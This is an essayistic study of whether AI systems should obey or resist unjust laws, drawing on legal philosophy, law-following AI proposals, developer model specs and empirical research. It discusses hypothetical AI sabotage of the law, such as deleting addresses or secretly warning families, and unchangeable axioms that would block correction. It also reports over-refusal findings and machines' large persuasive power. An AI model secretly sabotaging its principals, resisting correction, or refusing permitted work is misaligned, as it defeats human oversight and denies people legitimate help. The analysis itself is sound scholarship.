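The philosopher Joseph Raz, a positivist, argued in 1979 that there is no general duty to obey the law, even in a good society. People have a duty not to murder, but they would have it even without a statute. In 1986 he argued that a government has authority over someone only if following its directives would help her act on the reasons that apply to her better than relying on her own judgement would. So an expert pharmacologist may not have to defer to the government about the safety of drugs, but she should still follow its traffic rules, because her expertise doesn't help her predict which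 side of the road other people will choose.

By this test, a machine has less reason to defer to parliament if it reasons about morality better than parliament does. But a machine that wrongly believed it reasoned better would reach the same conclusion, and people would have trouble telling the two machines apart.

Dyzenhaus reports that the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin resisted the idea that most subjects of most political communities in history had no moral duty to obey the law. Dworkin called the idea counterintuitive in a book manuscript, but left the remark out of the published version. The idea is less strange than it sounds if people have duties not to kill, steal or cheat whether or not they have a duty to obey the law.

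Martin Luther King Jr. defended breaking some laws and obeying others in his *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, which he wrote in April 1963 after police arrested him for marching in defiance of a court order. King had urged people to obey the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools, so he had to explain how to tell a just law from an unjust one. He gave several tests:

- An unjust law is out of harmony with the moral law, and degrades human personality.
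- A majority imposes it on a minority but does not make it binding on itself.
- The minority had no part in making it, because others denied them the vote.
- A law can also be just on its face but unjust in its application. A city may require permits for parades, but not use them to stop peaceful protest against segregation.

The tests about voting and about binding the majority are easier for a machine to check than the one about degradation, but applying them mechanically can give the wrong answer. A ban on driving by twelve-year-olds binds only a minority, who had no vote, but it is not unjust. The Hostage Decree is unjust, even though it binds every family in the country and a parliament that everybody elected may have passed it. To get both cases right, the machine has to know which differences between people matter and what degrades them.

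King also said that anyone who breaks an unjust law must do so openly, lovingly and with a willingness to accept the penalty. He thought a person who did this showed the highest respect for law. John Rawls made similar demands in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, usually meant to change the law or government policy. He thought people in a nearly just society generally have a duty to obey unjust laws that stay within certain limits. In his view, civil disobedience is justified against serious and clear injustice, normally after legal appeals have failed, and when it would not lead so many groups to disobey at once that the legal order broke down. Rawls distinguished it from conscientious refusal, in which a person declines to do what a law or order requires without necessarily trying to change anyone's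 mind.

### Machines that follow the law

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) asks why AI agents should be law-abiding, and quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's remark that machines, when they work properly, are "embodiments of law". A policeman who receives the Hostage Decree has to decide whether to carry it out. If a program selects the families and issues the warrants, its designers may already have made that decision.

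O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that AI agents should be designed to obey human laws. Agents that can do computer work as well as human experts will also be able to do things that would be crimes if a human did them. According to Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to refuse illegal orders even when obeying would serve their owners. An agent without this limit would be an "AI henchman". They also argue that law is a more legitimate standard than the values of AI developers, because developers do not represent society, while laws come from a political process in which other people have a say.

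The idea matters most when governments use AI. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, say that people must verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when instructed not to, before entrusting them with government power. This would protect people from lawless rulers but not from unjust legislatures. Suppose a minister orders the arrest of rebels' families, which no statute authorizes. A law-following machine would refuse, and he would have to find human officials willing to do it. But if parliament passes the Hostage Decree, and no higher law forbids it, the same machine would carry it out.

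Hernandez Delgado objects that designers must choose between the letter of the law and its spirit. A machine that follows the letter will look for loopholes, while one that follows the spirit has to work out the moral and social purpose of each rule, which brings back the disputes about values that the proposal was meant to avoid. The usual preference for the spirit is also dangerous when the law is unjust. The decree orders the police to detain members of the rebel's household, and its purpose is to put pressure on him through people he loves. If his sister moved out last week, police who followed the letter would leave her free, but police who followed the spirit would imprison her.

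Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that a robustly aligned system "will not comply with" laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find other cases harder, such as a tax law that mainly harms a minority with too little political power to change it. They also warn that machines choosing which laws to follow could make the law less clear, treat people unequally and eventually erode the rule of law. But a machine that never resisted any law would also cause problems.

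This answer is in some tension with the rest of Kolt and colleagues' proposal, which describes compliance with the law as a "lower bound" for ethical AI, to which developers can add further standards. That works when the law forbids things, since a machine can avoid fraud and also be kind, but it fails when the law commands something wrong. One of their approaches would have a machine follow the rules that would apply to it if it were human. The Fugitive Slave Act ordered every citizen to help catch fugitives, so such a machine would have had to help catch Ruth or fall below the lower bound.

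### Human rights as the standard

As one response, Kolt and colleagues suggest aligning AI with the universal human rights in international law, including where a country's own law violates them. This gives the machine a public text to apply, so its makers do not have to invent their own list of rights.

It works well against the Hostage Decree. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, forbids arbitrary detention. A government may suspend some of the treaty's protections in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, which is the defence the minister would use. But in 2001 the United Nations committee that monitors the treaty said the ban on taking hostages allows no such exception. The critic can cite that statement instead of having to prove that emergencies do not excuse hostage-taking.

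The treaty is less help to Daniel, because under it military service does not count as forced labour. This shows how governments agreed to treat conscription, but not whether they were right. A machine in 1850 would have had no such treaty to apply.

People also disagree about what the treaties mean. Dianne Pretty, a British woman dying of motor neurone disease, wanted her husband to be able to help her commit suicide without being prosecuted. In 2002 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the law against assisting suicide affected her right to respect for private life, but allowed Britain to keep the law. The court also rejected her claim that leaving her to suffocate would be inhuman treatment. Beyleveld argues that, under the PGC, the court was wrong to reject this claim. A machine that deferred to the court and one that interpreted the same treaty using the PGC would therefore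 reach opposite conclusions about whether Britain had violated her rights.

### What developers tell their models

Kolt and colleagues report that OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, requires them to comply with applicable laws. The Spec also ranks instructions in a "chain of command". A 2025 version told models not to make themselves enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing.

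Anthropic's first constitution for its model Claude, from 2023, included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and on Apple's terms of service. According to Kolt and colleagues, the revised constitution of 2026 does not incorporate legal texts in this way. It treats conscience as a backstop for when the law permits something terrible or changes for the worse. Claude may disagree and may decline to help as a conscientious objector. But Anthropic does not want it to resist human oversight by deception or sabotage, and for now wants it to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing.

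Kolt and colleagues note that companies including Google also prohibit people from using their systems for illegal activities. In Boston in 1851, such a policy would have stopped a chatbot from telling Ruth's friends how to hide her. To avoid that result, a developer needs to make an exception for unjust laws and decide who applies it.

### Arguing, declining and acting

Suppose a government uses a machine to find the relatives of escaped rebels, and the machine concludes that the Hostage Decree is unjust. It could respond in three ways:

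| Response | Example | If the machine is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing | It gives a judge its premises and proof | The judge can reject the argument |
| Declining | It openly refuses to search for the relatives | A just law goes unenforced until someone else does the work |
| Acting against the law | It deletes the addresses or secretly warns the families | The damage may come before anyone can review the decision |

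Arguing against an unjust law needs the least justification. A machine, like a citizen, may say that a law is unjust while obeying it. To justify declining to help enforce the law, we must also assume that the machine's judgement is good enough to act on. If the machine wrongly decided that restraining orders punish people without trial, and refused to process them, violent men would remain free to approach their victims.

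The consequences of declining also depend on who else can do the work. When one clerk refuses, another can replace him, so a decree fails only if many clerks refuse independently. If the same model processes every warrant in the country, its refusal amounts to a veto, which would be welcome against the Hostage Decree but alarming against an ordinary court order. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a school that a federal court had ordered to admit them. A machine with the governor's axioms could have helped him by refusing to enrol the students.

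Acting against the law needs the strongest premise, and the machine cannot easily meet the conditions that King and Rawls set. It can act openly, but not by secretly deleting addresses, and it is unclear whether it can accept a penalty. Hernandez Delgado suggests that the law could treat AI agents somewhat like Spanish investment funds, which can own a separate pool of money and pay fines from it without being legal persons. Such a fund could compensate victims of a mistake, but paying from it would not show sincerity as King's willingness to go to jail did.

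A machine could therefore be right to argue against a law that it should not sabotage. For the Hostage Decree, open refusal also seems justified, even if the decree counts as law. Helping would make the machine part of the hostage-taking, and the case against the decree does not depend on a subtle moral judgement.

### When the proof is wrong

A machine that claims to have an irrefutable proof may persuade officials to stop thinking. This is useful if the proof is sound, but a faulty proof could justify the very law it should condemn. Consider this argument:

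1. Every law is morally binding.
2. The Hostage Decree is a law.
3. Therefore the Hostage Decree is morally binding.

A programmer might take line 1 from Beyleveld and Brownsword, for whom it is true by definition, and line 2 from a government register of statutes. A proof assistant would accept the argument because both lines use the same symbol for "law". But "law" means "a rule that there is a moral right to enforce" in line 1 and "a rule that parliament passed" in line 2. Beyleveld and Brownsword find this confusion in the charge that natural law theory makes people reactionaries. A programmer can prevent it by using one symbol for rules that parliament passed and another for rules that there is a moral right to enforce, whichever is called "law".

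Treating a conclusion as irrefutable makes such a mistake harder to correct. Suppose a machine is 99 per cent sure that the decree is just, and then receives evidence that is a thousand times more likely if the decree is unjust. By the standard rule for updating probabilities, the odds that the decree is just fall from 99 to 1 to 99 to 1,000, and the machine's confidence falls to about 9 per cent. If the machine had begun completely certain, the same rule would keep it certain, whatever the evidence.

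Beyleveld and Brownsword do not claim this kind of certainty for judgements about particular rules. They compare such judgements with criminal verdicts and mention the Maxwell Confait murder case in London, which involved a false confession. Three youths were convicted in 1972, and the Court of Appeal quashed their convictions in 1975 after experts re-examined the evidence about the time of death. The youths had been innocent all along, no matter how properly the first trial was conducted. Likewise, a rule may be unjust even though a machine has certified it as just.

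Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should suspect its own reasoning if it leads to a serious conflict with values that most people share, however convincing each step seems. Claude can find an argument for crossing one of its absolute limits interesting and still refuse to act on it. This is nearly the reverse of Spivack's proposal, in which proved principles override instructions. The constitution's approach protects people from a clever but mistaken proof that taking hostages is permissible. But most people's values can be wrong, so a machine in a slave society might distrust a sound argument against slavery. The harm is smaller if the machine can still publish the argument.

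A defender of moral proofs can reply that errors in a proof are easier to find than errors in ordinary judgement. Critics can test every line of a machine's argument if it publishes its axioms, definitions and evidence, but they have little to examine when a minister says that he has weighed everything carefully. Because Carmo and Jones's rules were in print, Kjos-Hanssen could show that some of them lead to absurd duties. Anyone who opens the Isabelle file for the PGC can see that the proof never uses the fact that the agent acts.

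The reply is good, but publishing the code is not enough. The families of rebels also need the premises in ordinary language, access to the evidence against them, including police files, and a court that will hear their objections before the arrests.

Somebody must also be able to change the machine after finding an error. Kornai and Bringsjord's group both want moral principles that nothing in the machine can override, but that would protect bad axioms as well as good ones. Beyleveld and Brownsword hold that people have a duty to accept disputed decisions only if further debate remains possible, a condition worth applying to the machine too. If its designers make the axioms impossible to change, the machine will keep using an axiom even after critics prove it false.

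## Testing language models on unjust rules, and people on moral arguments

Tests suggest that current language models can often tell an unjust rule from a just one, even though their values come from training and from principles their developers chose. This suggests that a machine doesn't need a proved morality to reason about right and wrong. But models may not act on their judgment that a rule is unjust, just as people may not act on a good moral argument.

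### Requests for help breaking a rule

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, had a language model write 1,290 messages in which an imaginary user describes a rule and asks for help breaking it. In the control cases the rule was fair and properly applied. In the others there was one of four reasons why it might not deserve obedience:

- **Illegitimate authority:** whoever made the rule had no right to make it, perhaps because they had seized power.
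- **Bad content:** the rule itself is indefensible, for example because it distributes burdens unfairly.
- **Unfair application:** the rule is reasonable, but the authority enforces it selectively or retroactively.
- **Justified exception:** the rule is valid, but this user has a compelling reason to break it, such as a conscientious objection.

The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, including national governments, employers, landlords, schools and families. Pattison and colleagues sent the messages to 18 model configurations from seven model families, counting the same model with its reasoning mode on and off as two configurations. Another model then classified the replies without being told which model had written them.

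| Reply | Rule with a defect | Fair rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gave usable help | 24.6% | 4.2% |
| Refused or deflected | 75.4% | 95.8% |
| Discussed whether the rule deserved obedience | 57.5% | 4.5% |

The second row includes replies that offered sympathy or general information but not the help the user wanted. Some of these refusals have a good explanation, because helping would have required knowledge that other people could use to do harm. An automated check flagged 57.4 per cent of the defective-rule cases for this reason. The models still refused in 59.6 per cent of the remaining cases.

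The models differed widely. A small version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 helped users break 7.7 per cent of the defective rules, and xAI's Grok 4 helped with 58 per cent. But Grok 4 also helped users break 33.5 per cent of the fair rules, so it was more permissive, not better at telling fair rules from defective ones. Extra reasoning made little difference to GPT-5.4, which helped in 9.7 per cent of the defective-rule cases with its reasoning mode on and 9.9 per cent with it off. Pattison and colleagues rated the Gemini and Claude models best, but found no model that readily helped users break defective rules and rarely helped them break fair ones.

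These results count against the irrefutability claim. With no theorem to guide them, the models discussed whether a rule was legitimate about thirteen times as often when the rule was defective as in the control cases. The figure of 57.5 per cent is probably too high, because the judging model counted discussion where human reviewers found none. A reply also counted as discussion if it considered the defect and concluded that the rule was fine. The models didn't have to discover the injustice either, since each message contained the facts that showed it. Even with these limitations, the difference from the control cases is large.

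Discussing the defect made little difference to whether a model helped. Models discussed it in 56.5 per cent of refusals and, the published percentages imply, in about 61 per cent of helpful replies. A proved morality would not by itself close the gap between recognising that a rule is unjust and helping someone break it, because a model could recite the proof and still refuse.

Some of the refusals are easier to defend than the name "blind refusal" suggests, because the model has only the user's side of the story. If a tenant complains that a landlord changed the rules retroactively, the tenant may be mistaken or lying, and the model cannot check with the landlord. In the experiment, the user's account is true by design, but in public use there is no such guarantee.

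The experiment also didn't test whether models would argue against an unjust rule, which is what matters most for the proposal. Pattison and colleagues wanted to see whether models would help people break the rule, so they excluded requests for help with a complaint or a lawyer. Arguing against a law needs much less justification than helping someone break it, so a model that failed this test by refusing to help might still have written an excellent speech against the rule.

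Finally, the cases are artificial and the injustices obvious. A filter kept only cases where no reasonable person could defend the rule and a politically moderate observer would see the problem at once. The Fugitive Slave Act would pass that filter today, but it might well have failed in 1850, because moderate politicians had just voted for it. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model would recognise an injustice that most respectable people around it still accept.

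### Requests that breach the laws of war

Refusing is sometimes the right answer. The International Committee of the Red Cross has identified 161 customary rules of international humanitarian law, which limits what armies and armed groups may do in war. The rules include bans on hostage-taking and collective punishment, so the Hostage Decree would breach at least two of them if the rebellion amounted to an armed conflict.

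Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, wrote 322 requests that would violate these rules and put them to eight models that were current in early 2025. Three other models voted on whether each reply was a refusal and whether it gave reasons. Refusal rates ranged from 88.82 per cent for Mistral Large to 100 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The share of requests refused with an explanation varied far more, from 7.76 per cent for OpenAI's o3-mini to 80.12 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When asked whether guards could publicly beat prisoners as a deterrent, o3-mini only apologised and declined, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet cited the United Nations torture convention and the principle of human dignity.

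A model that refused every request would get a perfect refusal score on this test and help nobody in Pattison and colleagues' experiment. A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of moral understanding. Explanations are better evidence, but they are also easy to produce on demand. When Mavi and colleagues added an instruction listing acts that the law forbids, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of explained refusals rose from 24.53 to 98.45 per cent. The instruction had supplied many of the reasons. (It worked less well on o3-mini, whose rate rose only to 32.30 per cent.)

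The requests were also simple and explicit. A commander is more likely to ask for a plan that turns out to break the law than to ask how to terrorise civilians. *WARBENCH* (2026) comes closer to that situation, with 136 military scenarios. Its compliance scores range from 31 per cent for a very small model to 92 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's tendency to refuse did not predict how lawful its answers were, and even the advanced models sometimes misjudged whether an attack would be proportionate.

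None of the models in *WARBENCH* refused a scenario set in post-Soviet Eurasia, although some of them refused equally violent scenarios set elsewhere. Formal rules are good at preventing this kind of fault. Checking the models' judgements against Gensler's axiom that one must judge similar cases similarly would reveal it, and a rule that doesn't mention places cannot treat them differently. So although a model doesn't need a proved morality to recognise a war crime, formal checks could make its judgements more consistent.

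### Models as judges

A critic who wants a court to reject a law has to persuade a judge. Several experiments compare human judges with language models in cases where the law may conflict with sympathy or justice.

In the first, the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 31 American federal judges an appeal against a war crimes conviction. They varied whether precedent supported the conviction, and whether the defendant was a remorseful man who had gone on to work for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who mocked the tribunal. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave each of the four versions to GPT-4o 25 times. When precedent supported convicting the remorseful man, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time. Law students did so about 91 per cent of the time, and the judges about 40 per cent. The judges' figure is rough because there were so few of them, but it is far below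 the other two.

The second experiment used an ordinary car accident. A badly injured passenger was due $750,000 for pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life under Nebraska law, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. The judge had to decide which state's law applied. Posner and Saran (2026) report in *Silicon Formalism* that 61 federal judges reached the legally correct answer only 52 per cent of the time. GPT-5 reached it in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro was also right every time, but two less capable models were right only 50 per cent of the time. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the party that the materials made more likeable.

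The judges tended to err by not applying the cap. The law required it in 46 per cent of their cases, but they applied it in only 31 per cent. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges wanted the victim to receive full compensation whether or not they liked her. They also doubt that all of these decisions were errors, because one of the two legal tests in the experiment leaves a judge some discretion. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap as unconstitutional in 2019, after the judges had taken part.

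Neither case involves a wicked law, so the experiments don't show what GPT-5 would do with the Hostage Decree, but they do suggest a worry. A judge who stretches a rule to compensate an injured woman might also find a way to release a rebel's sister. A machine that always applies the rule would reason validly from the statute to her imprisonment, and might never consider an argument that the statute is unjust.

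Human flexibility also carries a risk, because a judge who can depart from the law for the sake of justice can also do so out of prejudice. Models that imitate people can reproduce this prejudice. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors with various political views and backgrounds, and collected 432,000 decisions. The simulated jurors were generally harsher towards defendants whose background was opposite to their own. Emotional statements by defendants could also backfire, since jurors might take them as a sign of guilt.

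*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) examined how language models balance law against justice. Its six experiments, covering about 50,000 decisions, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople, lawyers and judges. The people gave weight to both law and justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents changed little.

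The models could therefore consider justice, but the instruction determined whether they did. Whoever writes the instruction has a good deal of control over whether a model considers a moral argument against a statute. Chief Justice Taney in effect adopted the first instruction when he wrote that the injustice of slavery laws was not the court's business. A critic facing a machine judge with the same instruction would have to argue from the constitution or a treaty, no matter what she could prove about morality.

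Even if a human judge makes the decision, using a machine's proof could weaken the ruling. *AI and the Erosion of Law’s Moral Authority* reports experiments in which people granted a judicial opinion or a statute less moral authority the more its makers used AI. A critic of a law may therefore do better to defend the premises in her own words and use the machine to check that the conclusion follows.

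### Whether moral arguments change what people do

No argument persuades every possible mind, but the audience for an argument against a law is human, and experiments can measure how people respond. The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel had reason to be pessimistic about the effect of moral arguments, because he and Joshua Rust had earlier found that ethics professors behave only about as well as other professors.

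For *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. The students read an article, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic in small groups for 50 minutes. The researchers then used 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants to see what 495 of the students had bought.

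| | Studied meat | Studied giving |
|---|---|---|
| Larger purchases containing meat, before the class | 52% | 52% |
| Larger purchases containing meat, after the class | 45% | 52% |
| Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 43% | 29% |

"Larger" means at least $4.99, roughly the price of a meal. The students who had studied meat left it out of about one in seven meals that would otherwise have contained it. In a follow-up the next year, the share of meals with meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent among students who had taken a similar class and stayed constant in a comparison group.

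This is good evidence that teaching a moral argument can change behavior, because the researchers measured purchases instead of relying on students' own reports. But it doesn't show that the argument's logic caused the change. The students also talked to one another for most of an hour, and a sympathetic teaching assistant or the fear of looking callous may have mattered as much as the article.

Experiments on giving come closer to testing the argument itself. Schwitzgebel and Christopher McVey at first found that a moving story about a person in need raised donations while a philosophical argument did not. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman then held a contest for an argument that would work. Participants had a one in ten chance of winning $10 and decided in advance how much of it to give to charity. Those who read no argument gave about $2.60 on average, and those who read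 the winning entry, by Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer, gave about $4. In outline, the entry ran:

1. A donation of $25 can prevent a child in a poor country from going blind from trachoma, an eye infection.
2. Most people would pay at least $25,000, if they could, to save their own child's sight.
3. The suffering of a child in a poor country matters more than a thousandth as much as the suffering of one's own child.
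4. So it is good to give to a charity that prevents blindness from trachoma.

The argument succeeded without an irrefutable axiom. An egoist can deny the third line, but few parents would like to say aloud that a stranger's child matters less than a thousandth as much as their own. A critic of a law likewise needs a premise that the audience finds hard to reject. The entry also describes children slowly going blind, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of that description. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) cites earlier research in which reasoning with no emotional appeal often failed to change moral positions.

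People in these experiments had only a burger or part of a $10 bonus to give up. A legislator who votes against the Hostage Decree may lose his seat, and a slaveholder who accepted the argument against slavery stood to lose his fortune. The experiments show that an argument can move people when acting on it requires little sacrifice, but they can't show that it would move people who profit from the injustice.

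### Persuasion by machines

Machines are now better than expert debaters at changing people's opinions in written conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI moved it another 4.6 points. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to the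 various groups of human persuaders.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more text, faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An earlier large study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), also linked persuasion to the number of factual claims in a conversation, and found that methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

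By contrast, the proof against the Hostage Decree is three lines long, and a hundred more facts would not make it stronger. A machine might persuade more legislators by giving them many statistics about detention than by showing them the proof, but its success would not depend on whether the proof was sound.

Other experiments show that a change of mind reveals little about who was right. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), participants judged two versions of the trolley problem and then read a language model's counterargument. About 32 per cent reversed their judgement on whether to divert the trolley with a switch, and about 37 per cent reversed theirs on whether to push a man off a footbridge. This looks rather like the "random walk" that Wei Dai suspected in moral reasoning.

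*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used a chatbot instructed to try to change people's ratings of immoral acts on a scale from 1 to 9, raising ratings below 5 and lowering those above 5. If the right rating for an act was 8, the chatbot would have pushed everyone who chose 8 away from the right answer. A parliament that hears an argument from such a machine therefore needs a way to test it that doesn't depend on how convincing it feels.

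Changing someone's opinion may also do little to make them act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models talk to British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, a conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the conversation that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Of eight strategies, giving people information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting them to sign.

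Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already supported it. If legislators respond similarly, a proof against the Hostage Decree might soften its supporters' views without changing their votes. The critic might gain more votes by approaching members who already dislike the decree but have kept quiet, and asking them for something specific. This is a guess, since signing a petition in a paid survey is much easier than defying one's party.

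### How slavery and footbinding ended

History offers evidence about decisions with far more at stake. In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah studied the end of duelling in Britain, footbinding in China and slavery in the British Empire. He found that the main arguments against each practice were familiar long before it ended. People could see that a duel doesn't show who is right, and Chinese critics had condemned footbinding for centuries. Lincoln thought arguments fail with people who deny the axioms, and Appiah's cases suggest they can also fail with people who have no good answer to them.

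In Appiah's view, what changed was the link between the practice and honour. At the end of the nineteenth century, Chinese reformers such as Kang Youwei complained that footbinding led foreigners to ridicule their country. Families joined societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet, so a girl with natural feet could still find a husband. The custom had lasted about a thousand years, but it largely disappeared within a few decades. In Britain, working people came to see slavery as an insult to everyone who laboured with their hands.

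Argument can still help. Foreign ridicule could shame Chinese reformers only because some people already thought footbinding was wrong, and arguments may have helped to persuade them. Honour can also protect an injustice. Appiah's book also discusses men who kill female relatives to restore their family's honour. Slaveholding gentlemen cared about their honour too. People still have to work out which practices deserve shame, and a sound moral argument could help them do so.

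Elizabeth Anderson, an American political philosopher, puts more weight on conflict. In *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014), she argues that power distorts moral reasoning. People who benefit from an unjust practice easily find excuses for it, and those they mistreat lack the power to correct them. Arguments among the powerful are therefore seldom enough. In the British case, opponents of slavery also sent mass petitions to Parliament and refused to buy sugar grown by slaves, and enslaved people rebelled. Tens of thousands joined a rising in Jamaica that began at Christmas 1831, and Parliament voted to abolish slavery less than two years later.

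Anderson thinks such action can frighten people and also improve their moral beliefs. Planters had claimed that slaves were content, and a rebellion is strong evidence against that. It also makes it harder to deny that the rebels are agents with purposes of their own, which was a premise in the argument against the Fugitive Slave Act. Anderson also calls emancipation an experiment in living, because it tested predictions that free Black workers would be idle or that society would collapse. A social movement can produce evidence for premises like these, which a proof has to take as given, and can make legislators pay attention to people they had ignored.

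Historical cases like these have no control group, so we can't tell whether the Jamaican rising or the abolitionists' pamphlets mattered more in the 1830s. Appiah and Anderson also chose practices that did end, so their cases can't show how often shame or protest fails. But the cases involve real legislators deciding about real injustices, unlike the experiments with burgers and petitions.

They also show that a legislature can reach the right conclusion without accepting the argument for it. The Act of 1833 set aside £20 million to compensate slaveholders for the loss of their property. It gave the people it freed no money and required most of them to keep working for their former owners for several years.
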